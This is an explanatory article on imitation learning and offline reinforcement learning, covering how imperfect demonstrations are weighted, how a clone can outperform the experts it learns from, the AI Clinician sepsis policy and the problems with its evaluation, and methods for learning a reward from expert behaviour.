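The other test used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher and student were Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 270 million parameters, respectively. Before training, the student solved 9.09% of the problems. To make the teacher noisy, Sriraman and colleagues raised its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where its answers often turned into random characters.

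With the cleaner teacher, every on-policy method clearly beat cloning, and the forward versions reached about 40%. With the noisy teacher, cloning and both versions with random picks stayed at 0%, while the greedy reverse version exceeded the student's original 9.09%. The paper is inconsistent about the greedy forward version, reporting success in the appendix but not in the main text. A teacher that solves nothing can still help because a high temperature flattens its probabilities without changing their order. At a sensible point in a solution, the best next token therefore still has the highest probability.

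These experiments are small, and the remedy requires an expert who is still available and can comment on many attempts. A surgeon can't review a million attempts as a teacher model can, and the people whose work is described in a hospital's old records may have left years ago.

### Giving better demonstrations more weight

If nobody can answer the learner's questions, it has to make better use of the recordings it has. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) calls discarding the poor ones the naive solution. Discarding them requires knowing which ones are poor, and it shrinks an already small dataset. Many methods therefore keep every recording but give some steps more weight.

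Wu and colleagues base the weights on *confidence scores*, each of which is the probability that a recorded step came from the best policy in the mix. If several people judge the same step, the score can be the share of them who approve of it. If a third of all the steps come from the best policy, a step with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ ⅓ = 2.7, and a step with a score of 0.1 gets 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the weighted steps have the same distribution as steps from the best policy alone.

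People have to score only some of the steps. One method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier on the scored steps and uses it to score the others, but the classifier's errors carry over into the weights. The alternative, IC-GAIL, avoids this by mixing the learner's behaviour with the poor part of the records and training the learner until the mixture matches the whole data set. Both build on *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the learner's steps from recorded ones. The learner earns reward for steps that the discriminator misclassifies as recorded, so it needs new trials.

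Wu and colleagues tested 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on five simulated movement tasks. A third of the data came from a fully trained policy and the rest from two half-trained ones, and 20% of the steps had scores. IC-GAIL came close to the fully trained policy in four tasks, though it learned more slowly than 2IWIL. GAIL, which did not use the scores, did far worse on the same data. Training on only the scored steps was not enough either, so the unscored steps helped.

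Adding random errors to the confidence scores did little harm in the one task where Wu and colleagues tried it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores came from a classifier instead of human judges. Human judges may share a bias, such as a preference for a smooth style, and errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Confidence scores can also require much of the information that a reward would provide. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no scores when it compared these methods with others, so it used the demonstrators' rewards instead.

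Some methods don't need scores. *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* derives the weights from GAIL's discriminator and the current policy during training. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) adjusts them using a second loss that measures how good the resulting policy is. The survey also covers a form of repeated cloning that weights each recorded action by the probability the previous clone gave it.

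Repeated cloning strengthens the most common action, whether or not it is right. In the doorway example from the first section, if 90% of the recorded steps go forward and 10% go left into the frame, the weights turn these shares into 0.81 and 0.01, and the next clone goes forward almost 99% of the time. But if only 40% go forward and 60% go left, the shares become 0.16 and 0.36, and the next clone goes forward 31% of the time.

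A small set of trusted recordings can help the learner. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) studies a few expert runs combined with a larger set from weaker policies, which is easier to collect. A policy cloned from the pooled data performs worse than the expert, and more data of the same kind doesn't close the gap. If a tenth of the runs come from an expert who scores 1.0 and the others from people who score 0.4, the clone approaches the average score, 0.46. The remedy is again to train a discriminator to tell the expert runs from the pool. A step that is twice as common in the expert runs as in the pool gets a weight of 2. In the experiments, this worked with a single expert run.

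| Method | What someone must supply | New trials? |
|---|---|---|
| 2IWIL and IC-GAIL (Wu and colleagues) | Confidence scores for some of the steps | Yes |
| *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* | No extra labels | Yes |
| *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* | A way to judge the trained policy | Depends on the imitation method |
| Repeated cloning | No labels, but the right action must be the most common | No |
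| Weighting by likeness to expert runs (*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*) | At least one run known to be expert | No |

*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) argues that favouring steps that resemble the expert's wastes good behaviour that happens to differ from the few expert runs available. For example, a novice who drifts against the door frame and then gets free has recorded a recovery that the expert never needed, but a discriminator would give it almost no weight. To keep such steps, the learner has to evaluate them by where they lead, which requires a reward.

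### Can a copy outperform the expert?

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) argue in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of the demonstrations limits how well an imitation learner can perform, unless the learner also has a reward or some other correcting signal.

If several experts contribute equally to the records in every situation, a perfect clone takes each action as often as the experts do between them. Its expected score is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence*, then show how a clone can exceed this limit. The proof assumes that the clone acts as randomly as its data, but at a sampling temperature near zero, the clone takes the most common action every time. If its only expert chooses the wrong action one time in ten,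 the clone always chooses the right one and outperforms the expert. With many experts, a low temperature works like a majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models the moves as text, with no board, rules or ratings. Most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so the model can't learn the most common move for each one and has to carry over what it learned from similar positions.

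At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500 in games against the chess program Stockfish. For the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

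The model limited to players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger group, and they suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with added noise. Stronger players tend to make the same mistakes as each other. When a model does surpass its players, they describe the effect as the removal of errors, and they offer no evidence that it produces ideas beyond the experts' reach.

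To control the experts' errors, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a network of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew a fraction of it and held false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at temperature 1. For a typical fact, most experts were wrong, but their wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was still the most common one.

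The vote fails when people share a misconception, and Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often do. A clone can still be more accurate than the people it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60% on an even mix of questions. If 80% of the text on each field comes from the person who knows it, a clone that simply reproduces the text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. It doesn't need a low temperature to beat them, because the two experts don't contribute equally to each field. In the simulations, models also reached high accuracy when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

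A clone can therefore outperform its experts when their slips are independent or their knowledge is spread over many people, but not when most of them share the same error. A low temperature makes a shared error more frequent. If the expert at the doorway steps into the frame six times in ten, the greedy clone does so every time and never gets out, while the expert gets out 40% of the time.

To correct a shared error, the learner needs information that the demonstrations do not contain. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's program gets it through trial and error. The program observes how an expert moves from one situation to the next, works out the actions through its own exploration, and keeps comparing the expert's guidance with its own results. When the guidance no longer helps, it relies on its own experience. It earned up to 130% more reward than DQN, a standard RL algorithm that learns without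 an expert. That figure measures how much a flawed expert helped the program. To outperform the expert, the program still needs a reward and the freedom to explore.

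## Learning from past records when new trials are not allowed

A hospital's records show what doctors did and how their patients fared. The outcomes provide a reward, which demonstrations lack. Offline RL is meant for cases like this, where records exist but nobody may try out a new treatment on patients just to see what happens. In principle, it can even correct an error that most experts share, as long as someone in the records sometimes did better.

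### Joining parts of different runs

Suppose the records of the robot in the room contain only two runs. In run A, the robot starts in the far corner, walks straight to the spot in front of the doorway and then steps left into the frame, earning a reward of 0. In run B, it starts beside that spot, moves onto it and steps forward through the door, earning 1. Neither run goes from the far corner through the door. A clone trained on both runs steps into the frame half the time when it reaches the spot in front of the doorway, while a clone trained only on run B has no data on how to act in the far corner.

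Many offline RL methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward that follows action $a$ in situation $s$ if the best available actions come afterwards. When the action always leads to the same next situation $s'$, the estimates have to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Run B shows that stepping forward from the spot is worth 1, while run A shows that stepping left is worth 0. The larger number becomes the value of the step that brought run A to the spot. The same rule then carries the 1 back, step by step, to the far corner. A policy that always takes the action with the highest value follows run A to the door and run B through it. Researchers call this *stitching*, and it is a reason to keep failed runs, which a method that clones only the best runs would throw away.

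### Why offline RL has to be pessimistic

The formula's weak point is that it takes a maximum. Suppose that in the records 1,000 robots stepped forward from the spot and 900 got out, while one robot stepped right, bounced off the frame and happened to land outside. The average reward is 0.9 for stepping forward and 1.0 for stepping right, so the formula selects stepping right. A robot that could still practise would try that step again and soon correct the estimate. With fixed records, the error remains, and the formula passes the inflated value back to every situation that leads to the door.

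*Conservative* methods therefore subtract a penalty that shrinks as an action appears more often in the records. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action recorded $n$ times, stepping forward scores 0.9 − 0.03 = 0.87 and stepping right scores 1 − 1 = 0. *Policy-constraint* methods achieve a similar effect by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. But pessimism also gives a low score to a rare action that really is better, until the records contain more examples of it.

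In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard RL algorithm without such caution to records of patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm had plenty of evidence against aggressive treatment and rated minimal treatment higher, despite having almost no evidence about it.

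### How well the records cover the best policy

Kumar and colleagues worked out when offline RL can beat cloning with the same amount of data. Much depends on a number called $C^*$, which measures how well the records cover what the best policy would do. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of the best policy's decisions that consist of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of recorded decisions that do. $C^*$ is the largest ratio between the two:

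$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If the best policy takes twenty decisions to leave the room, the step through the doorway is 5% of its decisions. If that step is only 1% of the records, the ratio is 5, so $C^*$ is at least 5. Every ratio is 1 when the best policy produced the records. If the records never contain a step that the best policy needs, $C^*$ is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee.

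Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy (in earlier sections it was the expert), $N$ the number of recorded decisions and $|S|$ the number of distinct situations. The total reward of a run cannot exceed 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall of a cloned policy is at most about

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

and conservative offline RL can achieve

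$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

With 100 situations, a horizon of 20 and a million recorded decisions from a perfect expert ($C^* = 1$), the first term of the cloning bound vanishes, leaving a bound of 0.002, while the bound for offline RL is about 0.047. If the expert takes the best action only 95% of the time, $C^*$ is roughly 1.05. The cloning bound then rises to about 0.5, while the offline RL bound rises only to 0.048. With a hundred times as many of these imperfect records, the offline RL bound falls to about 0.005, but the cloning bound stays at 0.5. Because the bounds omit constants, these numbers show only how the bounds behave and don't predict any real robot's losses.

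A worse upper bound doesn't prove worse performance, but for perfect records Kumar and colleagues have a stronger result. For any method that learns only from the records, there is a task in which it falls short by about $|S|H/N$. Cloning already achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so without further assumptions offline RL cannot improve on it. The whole loss comes from situations that are missing from the records, where both methods can only guess. (If the records consist of $n$ runs of $H$ decisions each, then $N = nH$ and the loss is about $|S|/n$, which agrees with the horizon-free guarantee for cloning that Foster and colleagues proved later.)

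### Where the reward helps

Kumar and colleagues prove that offline RL can outperform cloning even with expert data if few situations are critical, as the doorway is. Neither method has an advantage at the doorway. On the open floor, many steps are nearly as good as the best one. Cloning still trains the policy to reproduce the expert's particular mixture of steps there, while offline RL can use the reward to identify the steps that are good enough and choose any of them.

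The proof covers tasks with about one critical decision per run. It also assumes that the records contain every action in every situation a minimum number of times, which is a strong assumption for expert data. If the floor were a ledge with a drop on both sides, every step would be critical and the advantage would disappear.

A change in starting conditions also favours RL. If the expert always started in the middle of the room and the robot starts by the side wall, the records contain too few of the steps the robot needs, so $C^*$ is above 1 even though the expert made no mistakes. In AntMaze, a simulated task in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, cloning succeeded in 53.2% of attempts on the medium maze and tuned offline RL in 55.9%. With more varied starting positions, cloning succeeded in 55.2% and tuned offline RL in 67.0%.

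Noisy records can be more useful than expert ones if they include rewards. A clumsy expert records many recoveries that a perfect one never needs, and the rewards show which of them worked. Kumar and colleagues assume that the noisy records include a reasonable number of examples of every step the best policy takes often. The bound on offline RL's shortfall then grows with $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the length of the task, while the bound for a clone trained on the same amount of expert data grows with $H$. Making the task four times as long doubles the first bound and quadruples the second.

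#### Tests on simulated robots

Kumar and colleagues tested this with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline RL method that trains a neural network to give low values to actions outside the records. The table shows success rates on three simulated manipulation tasks, whose names list their stages. The expert data came from a script, and the noisy data came from failed attempts by a noisier version of that script. All data sets for a task were the same size.

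| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| close-open-grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the change of data. On open-grasp, tuned CQL beat cloning by 19 percentage points when both used the same expert data, and gained another 40 when it learned from noisy data instead. CQL with noisy data beat cloning with expert data by 71 points on the task with 80 decisions and by 59 on the one with 40. The theory predicts a larger lead on longer tasks, but these two also differ in other ways. The table doesn't include cloning on the noisy data, so we can't tell how much cloning would also have gained from the switch.

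Cloning did better than tuned CQL in some of the comparisons. On the large AntMaze with expert data, cloning succeeded in 4.8% of attempts, while tuned CQL never succeeded. On a task where a simulated hand learns to open a door from human demonstrations, cloning reached 86.3% and tuned CQL 79.1%, though the margins of error overlap.

Without tuning, CQL did no better than cloning on most tasks with expert data. On the medium AntMaze, it scored 20.8%, against 53.2% for cloning. Tuning it meant watching the value estimates during training, then adding one of two corrections, depending on whether the estimates became extremely negative or stayed stable. This can be done without new trials, but only by someone who knows what to look for. Kumar and colleagues also gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best result from any point in training. A team without a simulator couldn't identify that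 point or check whether its tuning of CQL had worked.

They also tested a compromise in which the learner estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on it just once. In seven Atari games with noisy data, this did significantly worse than full offline RL. A single improvement can only favour actions that led to good results given what the recorded players did next, and combining parts of different recorded runs into a good one often takes several rounds of improvement.

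### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Treating sepsis is a much harder test. Doctors use intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure. They disagree widely about doses, so a program that copies them will copy some mistakes. It may not be clear whether the treatment worked until weeks later, after dozens of decisions. Hospitals also cannot let a program experiment on patients.

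The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and divided each stay into four-hour steps. They used 48 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to cluster the patients' conditions into 750 situations. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. As a form of pessimism, they excluded any transition that occurred fewer than five times.

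On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, the estimated value of the AI Clinician's policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

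However, nobody had treated a patient according to this policy. Both findings are inferences from the outcomes of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

The estimated values come from a method called *importance sampling*. It looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and gives each of them extra weight to make up for how rare such matches are. If $R_i$ is the outcome of patient $i$, $\pi_b$ the doctors' policy and $\pi_e$ the policy to evaluate, the estimate from $M$ patients is

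$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the new policy always picks one treatment, and doctors choose the same one half the time. Each match multiplies a record's weight by 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and a single mismatch makes the weight 0. Over ten independent decisions, a record has a $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching on all ten, which gives it a weight of 1,024. About four of 3,855 patients would have a nonzero weight. One more or one fewer death among those four would change the estimated mortality by 25 percentage points.

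Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those 25 had unusually short stays, 3.7 four-hour steps against an average of 13, because a short stay gives the policy and the doctors fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. A newer paper about a sedative, *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, reports similarly small effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients and 8 out of 274.

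Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of exactly 0 by assuming that the AI Clinician takes its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. Every patient then stays in the calculation, but those whose doctors chose other actions usually count for very little. If doctors are equally likely to choose the recommended action or a particular alternative, choosing the alternative multiplies the patient's weight by a factor more than 2,000 times smaller than choosing the recommended action does.

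The patients whose records match a policy can also be unrepresentative. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, one estimator gave its highest score to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, placing it above even the doctors' policy. The only records that match this policy come from patients who needed neither treatment and were less ill to begin with.

Another approach is to build a model of how patients respond to treatment and test the new policy in it. This uses all the records, but a policy may look good because of errors in the model. For the same patients, Gottesman and colleagues calculated that the doctors' policy should be worth about 30 on their scale, and that a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50. The best policy in the model was valued at about 70, which implied that every patient would survive and also leave intensive care much sooner.

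#### The finding about matching doses

Mortality was lower among patients whose doses matched the recommendation, but this is weak evidence that the recommendations were good. Mortality forms a U when plotted against the gap between the actual and recommended dose, with its lowest point at zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone, and got U-shapes for those too. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

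This happens because doctors give high doses to very sick patients. Most doses are small, and a few are very large. Nearly any policy that mostly recommends small doses will therefore be close to the actual dose when the patient was not very ill, and far from it mainly when the patient was. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote this warning, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review of the field, also concludes that lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations does not show that following the model improves outcomes.

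#### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

Jeter et al. (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to reproduce the work and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors did. They also questioned the four-hour time steps and argued for a reward based on short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure.

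Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that their critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They accepted that importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy on the healthiest patients, but argued that this can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because their system prescribes more vasopressor than the doctors do. That answers the charge that the AI Clinician simply benefits from the same bias, but the evaluation still depends on a small number of matching patients.

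Their evidence that the data cover the recommended actions is also weaker than it sounds. They report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 situations. In the other 237, almost a third, doctors had chosen it at most 5% of the time. In another check, they simulated patients under the doctors' own policy and predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. This shows that the model describes usual care well, but not how well it predicts outcomes when care departs from it.

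The argument for rewarding survival after 90 days is stronger than the argument for rewarding short-term improvements. Earlier trials had shown that improvements in blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can accompany worse long-term survival. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, likewise warn that a program rewarded only for blood pressure may cause lasting harm by giving excessive vasopressors. Survival after 90 days is what matters to patients, but it gives the learner only one number for a long series of decisions.

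Komorowski and colleagues also wrote that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device that recommends patients' doses directly. They had published it as a proof of concept.

### What the records leave out

Records from more patients would help when the sample is small, but not when the records omit something that affected both the decisions and the outcomes. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. A program that learns from sales records with no information about holidays may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Pessimism about rare actions does not prevent this error, because high prices at busy times are common in the records. In intensive care, severely ill patients may get fluids earlier and still die more often.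 Early fluids will look harmful unless the records capture how ill those patients were.

One remedy is to find an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the action and affects the outcome only through that action. Fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how many people want to travel, so price changes that follow fuel costs can be used to find the true effect of price. In hospitals, differences in habit between the doctors who happen to be on duty might serve as an instrument, if those doctors treat similar patients. Shao notes that real data may not satisfy such assumptions, and that imitation may still match an expert when they don't. If doctors respond to things that nobody wrote down, it may be impossible to work out a treatment's effect from the records, even though the doctors' decisions are still worth copying.

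The learned policy also depends on how a program summarises the records and which treatments it can choose. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the process with the same data and algorithm but different random starting points. The new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. In another test, a program that could choose only whether to ventilate patients did so far too often. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. When it could also choose fluids and vasopressors, the overuse disappeared.

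### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Offline RL studies in medicine continue to report large projected gains. One from 2025, OVISS, used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. Its projected odds ratio for death was 0.81 if the model had set the timing, according to *ABC's of AI*, a guide for doctors who read such studies. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied conservative Q-learning to steroid doses and tested the result on a second database. Both studies are retrospective, so the objections to the AI Clinician's evaluation apply to them too.

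*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much can be learned from such records by examining ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive-care unit that other researchers had built from hospital records so that anyone could compare treatment policies. The simulation has 713 situations and 25 treatments, but only 2,238 of the 17,825 situation-treatment pairs occurred more than 20 times in the records. For the other 87%, the builders had to invent what happens next. By default, a rarely used treatment works like the average of the common ones in that situation. An alternative setting makes every rare treatment fatal.

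The table gives the estimated survival under each rule, and the highest survival possible if rare treatments were as good as they could be. BCQ and IQL are also offline RL methods. "Restricted" means the policy may use only the common treatments.

| Policy | Rare treatments fatal | Rare treatments average | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best restricted policy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| BCQ, restricted | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
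| BCQ, unrestricted | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| IQL, unrestricted | 78.0% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| CQL, unrestricted | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Under the default rule, choosing treatments at random is almost as good as following the doctors, which strongly suggests that the invented part of the simulation dominates the results. A perfect clone of the doctors would get the score in the doctors' row. Offline RL beats that score by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points under the default rule, but every one of these leads could disappear if the doctors' rare choices were good ones. Nearly half of the simulated stays under the doctors' policy include at least one rare treatment.

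Alif and colleagues call a comparison certified if one policy's lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. Only 6.6% of comparisons involving rare treatments met this standard. The share rises to 46.3% on the assumption that rare treatments are no better than the average of the common ones, but half of the added certifications fail if rare treatments have even 9% of their largest possible benefit. Restricted BCQ, for instance, beats the doctors only under that assumption. The assumption cannot be confirmed from the records, and doctors may well reserve an unusual treatment for the patients who need it.

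The researchers tested the method on a separate sepsis simulator whose workings they knew exactly, and none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. When they had to estimate the effects of common treatments from a limited number of simulated patients, as a real benchmark does, about one in ten certified comparisons was wrong.

Some newer systems balance imitation against value maximisation. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a language-model policy that does this when it chooses a treatment instead of during training. The model writes its explanation only after the choice, so the explanation cannot influence the treatment. Staying close to what doctors did also makes a policy easier to evaluate, because more records match it. Gottesman and colleagues conclude in their guidelines that RL from such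 records is most reliable for refining existing practice.

This caution can also make evaluation circular. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) judges its policy partly by how often the policy agrees with doctors, since it cannot be tried on live patients. A policy cloned from the doctors' decisions would score very well on that measure, and any policy would lose points for correcting their mistakes.

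### Trials at the bedside

The solution is to test the policy on new patients, which the developers of the AI Clinician have approached in stages. *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, a registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a "shadow mode" in two groups of British hospitals. The program makes recommendations from current patients' data, but the doctors on duty don't see them. Researchers can compare these recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This can reveal dangerous advice, but it cannot show whether patients would have done better with the program's advice, because nobody follows it.

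Doctors who see the advice have to decide when to trust it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study in which doctors received safe and unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward, notes that sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer. The researchers therefore defined "unsafe" as advice that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and asked an independent panel to confirm it. A system that improves on current practice will sometimes give advice that looks just as inappropriate, and the doctor has to tell the better advice from the unsafe advice, possibly without an explanation.

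The next stage is Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*. The program is to run in real time beside actual patients in four intensive-care units, where senior doctors will see its recommendations. The study is planned to have 64 participants, and a 2026 copy of the registry entry lists it as not yet enrolling. It is meant to test whether the system can work on a busy ward, in preparation for a large randomised trial that would measure whether patients benefit.

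## Learning the reward from people

Hospital records contain a reward, because they show which patients survived. But nobody can write down a reward for many other tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). People can still demonstrate such a task, rank several attempts at it, or pick the better of two attempts, and a program can learn a reward from any of these.

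### Working backwards from the expert

Inverse RL looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, but many rewards meet this condition. If the expert walks straight to the doorway and out, a reward of 1 for leaving explains it, and so does a penalty of 1 for every step spent in the room. A reward of 0 everywhere makes any set of demonstrations look optimal, because every policy then earns the same (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*).

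Two reward functions can both rank the expert first but score other behaviour very differently. For example, a robot that wanders for nineteen steps and then leaves gets full marks if the reward is for leaving, but nearly the lowest possible score if it loses a point for each step. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove that a reward can rank the expert first and still give two other policies the same score when one is far worse. They also cite proofs that the true reward cannot be identified from behaviour alone, whether or not the expert is perfect.

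*Maximum-entropy* inverse RL narrows the choice. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a version equivalent to

$$\max_{r} \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \max_{\pi} \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + H(\pi) \right) \right)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's *entropy*, which measures how random its choices are. The formula looks for a reward on which the expert does well compared with the best rival, and the rival gets a bonus for randomness. Under a zero reward only the bonus is left, so the best rival acts at random. An expert who walks purposefully to the door therefore rules the zero reward out.

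Suppose the only actions at the spot before the doorway are forward and left. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. If the expert goes forward 90% of the time, the reward for forward must be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than the reward for left. Adding 5 to both rewards would not change the policy, so this remaining ambiguity is harmless here. RL without the entropy bonus then goes forward every time, which removes the expert's slips. But if the expert goes left 60% of the time, the method infers that the reward for left is about 0.4 higher, and RL makes that mistake every time.

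Ho and Ermon prove more generally that if the reward can be any function, RL on the inferred reward, with the entropy bonus, produces a policy that takes each action in each situation exactly as often as the expert does. The method raises the reward for actions the learner takes less often than the expert and lowers it for actions the learner takes more often, until their frequencies match. Exactly matching a finite set of recordings would be undesirable, because the learner could never enter a situation that the recordings miss. Practical methods therefore restrict the reward or match the expert only approximately.

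This kind of matching has an advantage over cloning, which fits the expert's actions only in the expert's situations. With matching, the learner also loses reward for ending up where the expert never goes, which encourages it to return. But matching can require a lot of computation and many trials, since many inverse RL methods have to solve a whole RL problem for every reward they consider.

### A classifier as the judge

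GAIL, the adversarial method from the section on experts' mistakes, avoids that inner problem by training the policy and its judge together. The judge is a classifier $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a step came from the learner. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the entropy bonus. The classifier and the policy train in turn, as the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes, and the policy's reward is $-\log D$.

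When the learner and the expert supply equal amounts of data, the best classifier outputs, for each kind of step, the fraction of those steps that came from the learner. If the learner steps through the doorway a third as often as the expert, its share is 25% and the reward is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. If it bumps into the frame three times as often as the expert, its share is 75% and the reward is only 0.29. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere when the two behave alike. Every step then earns 0.69, so GAIL's reward can help the learner match the expert but gives it no incentive to do better.

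#### One demonstration and a million steps

*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach can work with very few demonstrations. Its method, LWAIL, replaces GAIL's classifier with a score based on the *Wasserstein distance*. If the learner's situations and the expert's are two piles of sand, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Calculating it requires a distance between individual situations, and straight-line distance can be misleading, for instance when two positions lie on opposite sides of a wall. LWAIL therefore first learns from random movement which situations lead to which, and uses this to measure the distance between them.

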